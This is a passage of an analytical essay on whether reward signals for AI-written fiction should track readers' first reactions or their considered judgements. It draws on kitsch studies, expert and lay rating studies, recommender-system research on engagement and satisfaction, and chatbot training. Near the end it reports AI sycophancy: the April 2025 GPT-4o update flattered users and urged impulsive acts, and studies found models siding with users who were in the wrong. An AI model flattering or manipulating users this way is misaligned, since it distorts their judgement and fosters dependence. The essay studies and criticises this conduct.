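The votes are not quite pure first reactions either, because participants had studied four definitions of kitsch and had just applied one of them to the pair when they said which story they enjoyed. They had therefore done a limited amount of the kind of analysis that changed people's ratings in the poster experiment. Klinge and colleagues asked readers to set kitsch aside when answering the question about enjoyment, but some may not have managed it.

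A reader who recognises a story as kitsch may still like it, partly because it is easy and conventional, and may give the same answer next week. Stefan Ortlieb, one of the three researchers, has proposed with Claus-Christian Carbon that people want kitsch more when they feel vulnerable and sneer at it when they feel safe. If so, a reader might love the stuffed lion on a bad evening and wince at it after a good night's sleep. Her later verdict would reflect her mood rather than a better understanding of the story.

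A follow-up could have the same people reread the pairs a week later and choose again, with their first answers hidden. Some votes would change by chance. In the small study of chatbot replies described earlier, about a third of judgements changed after three days. If a random third of the voters on each side switched, the AI stories' share would fall from 67% to about 56%. Chance alone could therefore explain a fall of that size, but a fall below 50% would be evidence that readers tire of kitsch, especially if a control group that did not reread the stories changed its votes less.

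Before the second reading, the researchers could ask readers which stories they consider kitsch, then classify the stories by their answers. This would avoid the risk of circularity in Meskin and colleagues' choice of bad paintings.

### Trained writers and general readers

Critics of AI fiction often appeal to expert judgement instead of second readings. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgements of 28 writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual US graduate degree in creative writing, with those of 516 college-educated readers. The MFA writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the manner of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Both groups then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing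 which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. The MFA writers never judged their own work.

The researchers first gave the models the same instructions as the human writers. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 authors. These are the shares of choices that went to the AI excerpt:

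| Question and type of AI excerpt | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Better writing, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |

The researchers report the shares after fine-tuning. The other shares are calculated from their odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one. With only two options, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio equals the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore corresponds to 58% of choices, not the 65% one might expect.

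Before fine-tuning, a reward model trained on the MFA readers' judgements of writing quality would have scored the AI excerpts about 1.0 lower than the human ones, while one trained on the general readers' judgements would have scored them about 0.3 higher. Fine-tuning the language model on the authors' books reduced the difference between the two groups, although general readers still favoured its excerpts by a wider margin.

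The experts changed their minds about AI writing because the writing changed. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the excerpts written from instructions and only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The MFA readers had tended to reject the detectable excerpts, and the density of clichés partly explained this. Trained readers can spot a cliché on a first reading, so their verdicts look like faster or better-informed first reactions. Nothing in the experiment suggests that these readers took longer to reach them.

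The experts also agreed with one another more. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the MFA readers scored 0.41 for writing quality before fine-tuning and the general readers scored 0.08. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low score to diverse tastes, but it could equally mean that many of them were close to guessing. Asking each of them to judge the same pairs again would help show which explanation is right, because readers choosing by taste should repeat their choices more often than readers who are guessing.

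Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for differences between readers in five existing datasets, which covered 101 readers and 1,471 stories or synopses. They described each text by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, ease of reading and how much the mood varies. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two texts that reader had rated higher, and recorded which features mattered most to its predictions. A program then sorted the readers into two groups by those features, without using any information about who was an expert.

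One group was mostly lay readers, whose ratings depended more on vocabulary, sentence structure and ease of reading. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose ratings depended more on the range of themes, the rhythm of sentences and changes in mood. Both groups included literature students. Marco and colleagues call the differences stable, meaning that the pattern recurred across datasets, but they did not follow any reader over time.

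The groups had also read different texts. The lay readers in one dataset compared writing by a small AI model with writing by average human writers, and preferred the AI text 58% of the time. The critics in two others compared AI writing with work by the novelist Patricio Pron or with stories from *The New Yorker*, and preferred the AI text 13% and 2% of the time. Some of that difference surely comes from the quality of the human writing. The features a reader's ratings appear to depend on may also reflect the texts she was given, since she can't reward varied themes if none of the stories have them. Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because both groups judged excerpts from the same writing task.

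### Why expert disagreement is not a change of mind

When experts see through an AI story that general readers like at first sight, it doesn't follow that general readers would see through it too if they reflected. The experts are different people who have read more and learned to value particular qualities, and many of them write for a living.

Suppose ten lay readers compare an AI story with a human one on Monday, and seven prefer the AI story. Ten critics read the same pair, and only three prefer it. On Friday the lay readers reread both stories. They might all give the same answers as before. Two might switch in each direction, leaving the split at seven to three. Or four might switch to the human story, which would match the critics' split. The Monday results are the same in all three cases, and only the third involves the preference flip that the argument assumes.

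A developer who wanted to substitute expert judgements for considered endorsement would have to show that reflection moves ordinary readers far enough towards the experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers favoured the AI excerpts in 57% of choices on writing quality before fine-tuning. A net switch of 8 choices in every 100 would put the human excerpts ahead, but matching the MFA readers would take a net switch of 30. The rereading experiments with Borges, Rushdie and Bierce give little reason to expect a change that large.

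Porter and Machery, Klinge and colleagues, and Chakrabarty and colleagues all compared AI and human writing, but none of them had the same readers judge the same texts a second time. Together, their studies show that the choice of raters can change what a reward model learns, but not whether giving the same raters more time would also change it.

Expert judgement may still be the right target for some purposes. A publisher who wants fiction for a literary magazine has good reason to care what trained writers think, even if most readers would never come to agree. But a developer who chooses that target is following the experts' taste, and can't also claim to be giving ordinary readers what they would want on reflection.

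### Users who ask for the same story again and again

How people use AI fiction outside rating studies gives some evidence about its lasting appeal. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed 573,453 English-language conversations from a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Users had agreed to have their conversations published. About 34% of the conversations involved fiction, broadly defined to include role-play, fan fiction and erotica. However, 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and if each user counts only once, the share of fiction falls to 7.1%.

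Many of these users made nearly the same request repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues grouped near-identical opening requests and calculated the share of each person's fiction conversations that were repeats. This share averaged 42% among people with at least two fiction conversations, 69% among the top 2% of users, and 85% among the ten most active. They call the extreme cases "infinite story demanders". Over several months, one person started almost the same scene thousands of times. A schoolgirl from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* unexpectedly goes into labour, and the chatbot wrote a slightly different ending each time.

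Each request produced a new story, so the user's persistence is weak evidence that any single version was good enough to read twice. It is better evidence of a lasting appetite for the premise, and perhaps for not knowing how the story would turn out. On Kivy's view, a second reading lacks suspense, but a chatbot that writes a new ending every time preserves it.

Repetition can also mean that the user is dissatisfied. Another person asked for dozens of versions of a time-travel story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, once 13 times in a row. Between versions, an ordinary scarf became magical and the characters gained new motives. Some of these requests look like an author revising a draft, in which case each new request may mean that the user disliked the previous version. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that pleasure in endless variation explains many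 cases. They compare these users with people who replay the same audiobooks for months.

Habit is harder to rule out as a reason for repeated use. Gupta and colleagues quote a Reddit user who had spent a week generating stories, called it an addiction and said it was "hijacking me". This person kept choosing AI fiction but, on reflection, apparently wished to stop. That considered judgement was about the activity rather than the stories, which may have been exactly what the user wanted each time. Someone else with the same record of requests might call it a harmless hobby and be glad of the time spent.

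The records can't separate these cases because they contain requests and replies but no later opinions. Gupta and colleagues do not know who the users were or whether they shared the stories with anyone. They also reasonably object to judging such fiction by literary standards, because predictability is not necessarily a fault in genres like erotica, where the reader has asked for it. An expert who marks the Meredith Lexington story down for its clichés may be right about the prose and still misjudge what its reader wanted. But a developer who counted every new request as approval of the previous story would make a different mistake, recording a dozen approvals in one session for stories that the user may have been trying to fix.

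## Engagement and satisfaction in recommender systems

Social media companies routinely treat repeated use as approval. Their recommender systems, the programs that choose what each user sees next, rank posts and videos mainly by predicting engagement signals, which are recorded behaviours such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Milli, Carroll and colleagues note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would stay on it for at least two minutes.

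A satisfaction measure records whether users think their time was well spent, based on what they say or on their later choices. Companies have far less of this information than engagement data, because most people never answer a survey. When engagement and satisfaction measures conflict, a platform faces a choice much like the one between first reactions and considered judgements. Researchers have studied this choice on platforms with a formal model and with experiments on thousands of people.

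### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a company can serve people badly even when it only wants to please them. In the paper's example, a party guest eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl before she notices what she is doing. Her host might conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, though she may be hoping he will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be a kindness. In the paper's model, which leaves out profit, the platform's owners want each visit to be as valuable to the user as possible, but they can observe only how much she consumes.

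Kleinberg and colleagues describe the user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the item in front of it, while System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. They count only System 2's preferences as what the user really wants, an assumption that some of the philosophers discussed earlier would dispute.

Suppose an app shows a reader very short stories, one after another. In the model, her visit goes like this:

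1. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app. It does so only if it expects the whole visit, including any stories she will read on impulse, to be worth more than doing something else.
2. While her reflective self is interested, each story is worth v̄ to it on average. Each story also costs W, the value of what she would otherwise have done with the time.
3. After each story, her reflective self still wants more with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and any further stories are worth nothing to it.
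4. Each story has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self. If it does, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides, and she leaves if it has had enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span". If T is the number of stories she reads and S is the visit's net value to her reflective self, their averages are

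E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the stories she reads until her reflective self has had enough. The second covers those she then reads on impulse. She loses W on each of these, and her reflective self gains nothing from them. If E[S] would be negative, she doesn't open the app, so both averages are zero.

Let v̄ be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.8. Her reflective self then wants five stories on average and gains 1 from each. The developer makes the stories more moreish, perhaps by ending each with a teaser for the next, and changes nothing else:

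| Moreishness (p) | Stories read per visit, E[T] | Value to the reflective self, E[S] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Up to the fifth row, the developer sees the amount of reading double and has no sign that anything is wrong. After one more small change, the reader deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement always peaks at the point where the visit has become worthless to the reflective self. They think this could explain why people who announce they are quitting a platform are often its heaviest users.

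More engagement can also mean more value. Suppose the developer improves the stories instead, so that p stays at 0 while q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and v̄ from 2 to 2.1. The reader now reads an average of ten stories rather than five, and the value of her visit rises from 5 to 11. That average is the same as in the fifth row of the table, where the visit was worth nothing, so a company that records only the average can't distinguish the two cases.

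Moreishness can benefit a reader when more tempting stories are also better. If v̄ = 2 + p, for example, the visit is worth most when p is about 0.55. She then reads 6.2 stories and gains 6.5, compared with 5 from stories that have no pull. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.90, at which point she reads 14.5 stories and gains nothing. A developer would therefore make this reader worse off by removing every cliffhanger or by adding as many as she would tolerate.

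Engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. If p stays at 0 while q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and v̄ falls from 2 to 1.4, the reader goes through ten instalments rather than five, but the value of her visit falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A padded serial has the same effect on a reader who wants to know how it ends. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value per item. Maximising engagement works well if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable.

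### How a platform could tell crisps from salad

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of surveys to check what the engagement data mean. If people report more satisfaction after longer visits, the company can keep using engagement. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The company can also count visitors, since longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest that some people have decided to stay away.

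Another test is to suggest that users take a break. This makes little difference to someone who wants to continue, but it gives someone who was staying only on impulse a chance to reflect and leave. If many users leave at the break, the content is probably moreish.

Offering a choice of items has a less predictable effect. More options make it more likely that one will suit the reader, but also that one will tempt her impulsive self. If each story has an independent 20% chance of tempting it, at least one of five will do so 67% of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though they also construct a case where it is lower.

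Kleinberg and colleagues assign no value to the impulsive self's pleasure in their model. Someone who reads five extra stories in bed and enjoys all of them counts as having lost five units, because her reflective self had wanted to sleep. Since this is an assumption of the model, its results cannot be used as evidence that such pleasure is worthless. The model also assumes that users foresee their own impulses well enough to stay away when a visit isn't worth it. If people can do this, their coming back is good evidence that they value what they found.

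### Return visits as evidence of utility

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose learning what users value from when they return. People often read one more item on impulse, but coming back days later is more likely to be a decision. Some returns are also impulsive, so the researchers don't count every return as a sign of value. They assume that impulse brings people back soon or not at all, while the effect of a useful visit lasts longer.

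They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. Here the events are one person's visits, and her rate of visiting at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)].

The background rate is μ. The sum runs over all her earlier visits, and s is the time since each one. The term with α₁ is the impulsive pull of that visit, and the term with α₂ is the pull of its usefulness. Each α is the average number of further visits that the earlier visit directly triggers, and each β is how fast the pull fades. The researchers assume β₁ is larger than β₂. In most of their simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive pull had dropped to 2% of its initial strength and the pull of usefulness to 37%.

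The sizes of α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw. The researchers describe each item by a list of numbers, which they take as known, and each user by two lists, one for what tempts her and one for what is useful to her. The closer an item's list is to one of hers, the larger the corresponding α. An algorithm searches for the two user lists and the fading speeds that make her actual visiting times most probable. The recommender ranks items by how closely they match her list for usefulness and ignores the other list.

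Suppose a user sees celebrity gossip on some visits and skiing lessons on others. After seeing gossip, she tends to return within the hour and then not for days. After seeing the lessons, she spreads her visits over the following week. The method would attribute her return visits to impulse in the case of gossip and to usefulness in the case of the lessons, even if she spent the same amount of time on both.

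Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method finds the right answer if the two pulls fade at different speeds, the user has seen sufficiently varied content, and what she sees does not depend on when she visited before. The last condition is hard to meet on a real feed, which usually changes in response to what a user has just done.

They tested the method only on synthetic data, generating visits from their own equation. Each simulation had one user, 1,000 items to recommend and up to six items per visit. The method recovered the user's two lists more accurately as the data grew, but not when both pulls faded at the same speed. Recommending by the estimated list for usefulness achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Recommending by the sum of both lists, which stood in for engagement, achieved only about half as much when temptation and usefulness were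 even slightly opposed.

These results show that the method works if people behave as the equation assumes. The simulations also used a lot of data. One used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, and someone who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike. This would help, but the estimates would then describe the group rather than any one person.

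### Habit

People also return out of habit. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction, and that someone may keep coming back even if a platform isn't meeting their goals. They answer that other studies have found a positive correlation between usefulness and long-term retention, so their method should at least be a better guide than engagement.

That answer is reasonable for an average user, but the method treats any pull that fades slowly as usefulness, and a strong habit also fades slowly. The algorithm would probably infer that the stories were very useful to the person who started almost the same *Doki Doki* story thousands of times over several months. It would infer the same for someone with an identical record who wished she could stop. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work, although they think it may play a major role in overuse.

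Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company seeking as many daily users as possible could make every session so moreish that impulse alone keeps bringing people back. Return visits are therefore better evidence when researchers also ask people, away from the app, whether they would like to use it less.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them, while hiding those tweets from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they reported which emotions it expressed, which emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like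 it on Twitter.

Overall, people wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary). For political tweets, they wanted the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations.

Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen engagement-ranked tweet would be rated higher than a randomly chosen recent one in about 52 comparisons out of 100, and in about 45 if both were political. Twitter's experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The audit suggests that the extra time came with very little extra satisfaction, but it doesn't support the claim that people dislike most of what engagement ranking selects.

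The political tweets that the ranking selected were angrier than the recent ones, by 0.75 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers with a worse opinion of that side. Across all tweets, the ranking made people feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and to reduce the other three emotions, because a company has reason to favour whatever brings users back.

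The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell mainly because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When people say what they want to see, they may simply be asking for more of what they already agree with.

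That trade-off may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility to the other side fell a great deal without narrowing the range of political views. The simulation had only about 20 tweets to rank, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

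### Recommending what people would ideally like to read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) gave people recommendations based on what they would ideally want and measured their reactions, whereas Milli and colleagues didn't show anyone a feed built from stated preferences.

They first had 898 people look at 52 social media posts about news articles and rate how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They used these ratings to train models to predict both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's interest in the other 42. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 posts, and each was randomly assigned one of three recommendations from the remaining ten articles: the one the models predicted they would actually most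 want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or one chosen at random.

Participants could accept the recommendation or take an article chosen at random. Whatever they answered, everyone then read the recommended article, so the later ratings didn't come only from people who had wanted it. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the "actual" and "ideal" recommendations were different articles:

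| Measure | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it (1 to 7) | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
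| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

People answered the questions about enjoyment and being better off in the same sitting, just after a single reading. A reward model trained on the enjoyment ratings would favour the scandal, and one trained on the "better off" ratings would favour the finance tips. Similarly, the crime story stayed ahead of the Borges story on enjoyment but not on whether readers would recommend it. Part of the apparent conflict between quick and slow judgement may therefore come from asking different questions.

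The two preferences probably conflict less often than the experiment suggests. Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles based on how far people's actual and ideal ratings of them diverged. Even so, about half of the people in the training study would have received the same article whether it was chosen by their actual or their ideal preferences, and the main comparison excludes these people.

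Among people in the training study whose two recommendations differed, the "actual" article scored only 4 points higher out of 100 for how much they actually wanted to read it (57 against 52, rounded), while the "ideal" article scored 15 points higher for how much they would ideally want to (65 against 50). So people who received the "ideal" article gave up little of what they actually wanted to read. If the model choosing the "actual" articles had been better at finding each person's guilty pleasures, people who received the "ideal" article might have lost more enjoyment, and the small advantage of "ideal" recommendations in willingness to use the service again might have vanished.

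That advantage is also only in what participants said they intended to do. The experiment lasted one session, nobody paid for anything, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone came back. The results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between two selves, but they don't show which recommender people would still be using after a year.

### Survey questions in the feed

Meta has since added survey answers to the ranking of Reels, Facebook's short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that randomly selected users see the question "How well does this video match your interests?" while scrolling and answer on a five-point scale. A model trained on the answers helps choose videos for everyone. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that this increased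 engagement, retention and satisfaction, and brought up more niche, high-quality videos. According to Meta figures cited by Social Media Today, the match between recommendations and users' true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%.

These are a company's claims about its own product. If they are true, using survey answers doesn't have to reduce clicks, although it did for Khambatta and colleagues. The results may differ because Meta asked a different question. Someone who loves football will say that a football clip matches her interests even if she wishes she had stopped watching an hour ago. The company can use her answer to learn her tastes, which would also raise engagement, but not to learn whether she was glad she spent the time watching.

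Researchers outside the companies have mostly studied smaller parts of the problem. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 Twitter users saw pairs of feeds made from the tweets in their own "For You" timelines, one ranked by a value they held and the other by Twitter's engagement ranking. They said which feed contained more content reflecting the value. People can hardly endorse a change they don't notice, so it is useful to test whether they recognise it, but this doesn't show whether they prefer it.

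*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults in the United States design news feeds for imagined people with particular stated values. It concludes that ranking by stated preferences is a promising complement to ranking by engagement. Participants thought platforms keep using engagement metrics because the metrics suit their business, not because they reflect what users value. They may be right, but people designing a feed for an imagined person can easily choose what that person ought to read, since they won't have to read it themselves when they're tired after work.

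*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that replacing behaviour with stated preferences is not a solution, because people often can't explain their own preferences. They know they like one plate of nachos better than another, but not how they reached that judgement. The article recommends adding self-reports to behavioural data, along with clues such as search queries and how quickly people interact with content. Its claim that people often can't explain their preferences agrees with Nisbett and Wilson's review and the poster experiment, but a survey that asks people only whether they want to see more of something doesn't require them to give reasons.

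### Differences between a feed and a story

The evidence against clicks does not apply directly to first reactions. Someone who clicks on a headline hasn't read the article and may not have thought about whether she wants to, whereas someone who gives a story 6 out of 7 has read it and answered a question about it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that rating is closer to a survey after the visit than to the number of stories read. They recommend using such surveys to check engagement data, so a developer who collects first reactions is already doing something similar.

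Reading time is a better literary counterpart to a click, but it is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Miall and Kuiken found that people read foregrounded passages more slowly, so a reader who lingers over a line may be admiring it, but she may also be confused or have stopped reading to do something else.

A single 500-word story also lacks most of what makes a feed risky in the model, because it has no next item for the impulsive self to start after the reflective self wants to stop. A paid rater usually reads to the end anyway, so a teaser in the last line can't lengthen her session. It could still raise her rating by making the story more exciting, but none of these experiments tested that.

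Serial fiction is more like a feed. A reader who starts another chapter at midnight because the last one ended on a cliffhanger is in the position that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, and so is someone whose chatbot ends each scene by offering to write the next. A company that trains its chatbot to prolong conversations is using an engagement signal in the ordinary sense, whereas a thumbs-up on a single reply is closer to a first reaction. The numerical example of padding also applies here, since a chatbot that stretches a mystery over ten scenes instead of five may hold a reader's attention throughout and still give her less than the shorter version would have.

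Return visits are even harder to use as feedback on one text. A visit may include several stories, and Agarwal and colleagues average everything the user saw in it. Their method would need many visits with different combinations of stories to separate one excellent story from four dull ones. Some requests also give people no reason to return if they are satisfied. A woman who asks for a poem for her parents' golden wedding may be delighted with it and never ask for another, but she might return within a minute if it got her mother's name wrong.

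The satisfaction measures in these experiments also fall short of considered endorsement. Milli and colleagues' participants answered several questions about each of about 20 tweets in one survey, and the researchers could not rule out that fatigue had affected the answers. Meta's users rate a video in the middle of scrolling. Khambatta and colleagues' participants said how much they would ideally want to read an article after seeing only a post about it. These questions required more thought than a click, but people answered them quickly. The experiments therefore compare behaviour with immediate opinion, and do not show whether people would have given the same opinion later.

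Asking readers whether they are "better off" may also work poorly for fiction. Most people can say how an article about pensions might improve their lives, but few could say how a ghost story might. A reader asked what she would ideally read may name the sort of book her teachers admired, which raises the problem of prestige again. Asking whether the story was worth the time it took would suit fiction better, since a reader can say yes simply because it frightened her.

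Researchers could separate the effect of the question from the effect of delay by having readers rate two stories for enjoyment and for whether they were worth the time, both immediately and a week later. If the ghost story wins on enjoyment and loses on worth both times, the conflict is between the two questions, and waiting would not resolve it. If it wins on both questions at first and loses on both a week later, readers' preference has reversed over time, which none of the recommender experiments was designed to detect.

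## Chatbots trained on immediate and on later ratings

In April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward it used to train GPT-4o. Such ratings are mostly first reactions. OpenAI finished releasing the updated model on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. It has published an account of what happened when the ratings gained influence over the chatbot.

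### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. The April update added a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that included fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about each user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

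A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same, because each signal's influence depends on its share of the total weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 lower than a frank one, while users' thumbs ratings score it 0.3 higher. A model starts out flattering people in half of its replies, and the developer trains it with an optimisation strength (β) of 10. If the primary signal has all the weight, the model ends up flattering people in less than 1% of its replies. This rises to 27% if the two signals have equal weight, and to 73% if the thumbs ratings have three-quarters of it. In this invented example, changing the weights takes the model from rarely flattering people to usually doing so, while users' opinions of flattery stay the same.

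Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before its release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy and were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave more weight to the users' response than to the experts' unease and released the update.

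By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from earlier that week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

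### What OpenAI's account can establish

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To measure that, the company would have to train the same model with every change except those ratings and compare the two. Neither post reports such a comparison, and OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" of what "may have" contributed. It also mentions that ChatGPT's memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. Outsiders cannot check any of this without the company's data.

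The account is more convincing about the decision to release the model, because OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it overrode its own testers. The A/B test also had a weakness, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. Any company that did this could expect better ratings whether or not its model had become more useful.

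The episode is weaker evidence that users changed their minds. OpenAI does not say that the people in the A/B test later came to dislike the replies they had approved. They may have tired of repeated flattery, which would fit the remark about interactions changing over time. But the people who complained may have been different users who disliked it from the start, or OpenAI may have withdrawn the model because of the risks while many people still enjoyed it. Only the first explanation involves a gap between first reactions and considered endorsement. OpenAI wished it had followed the judgement of its expert testers, who had also formed it before the release.

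In its first post, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not define the phrase. A company could measure long-term satisfaction by asking people a month later whether a conversation had helped them, or by counting how many still used the chatbot. A strong habit of using the chatbot would improve only the second measure. The longer post, published on 2 May, lists six improvements to OpenAI's process, none of which mentions long-term satisfaction. They include treating bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and letting volunteers try some models early. These changes should make it harder to release another sycophantic model, but they mainly add expert judgement and earlier feedback and do not measure what users think of a reply after a month.

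### Agreement that people rate highly

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a controlled comparison between an agreeable chatbot and a frank one, which the GPT-4o episode lacked. Their three preregistered experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. They studied "social sycophancy", in which a chatbot affirms a user's actions rather than her factual claims. Before the experiments, they tested 11 language models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged that someone was in the wrong in a dispute, the models sided with that person 51% of the time on average.

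In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from that forum. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum, wrote a message to the other person, and answered questions. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI model had written it.

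In the third experiment, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, explain that they instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable replies, in points on seven-point scales:

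| Measure | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI source (801 people) | Live chat about a real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

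People also trusted the agreeable replies more, and often described them as objective or fair. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither a machine-like tone nor the belief that an AI model had written the reply significantly reduced its effect on how people judged the dispute, so making a chatbot sound less friendly is unlikely to solve the problem.

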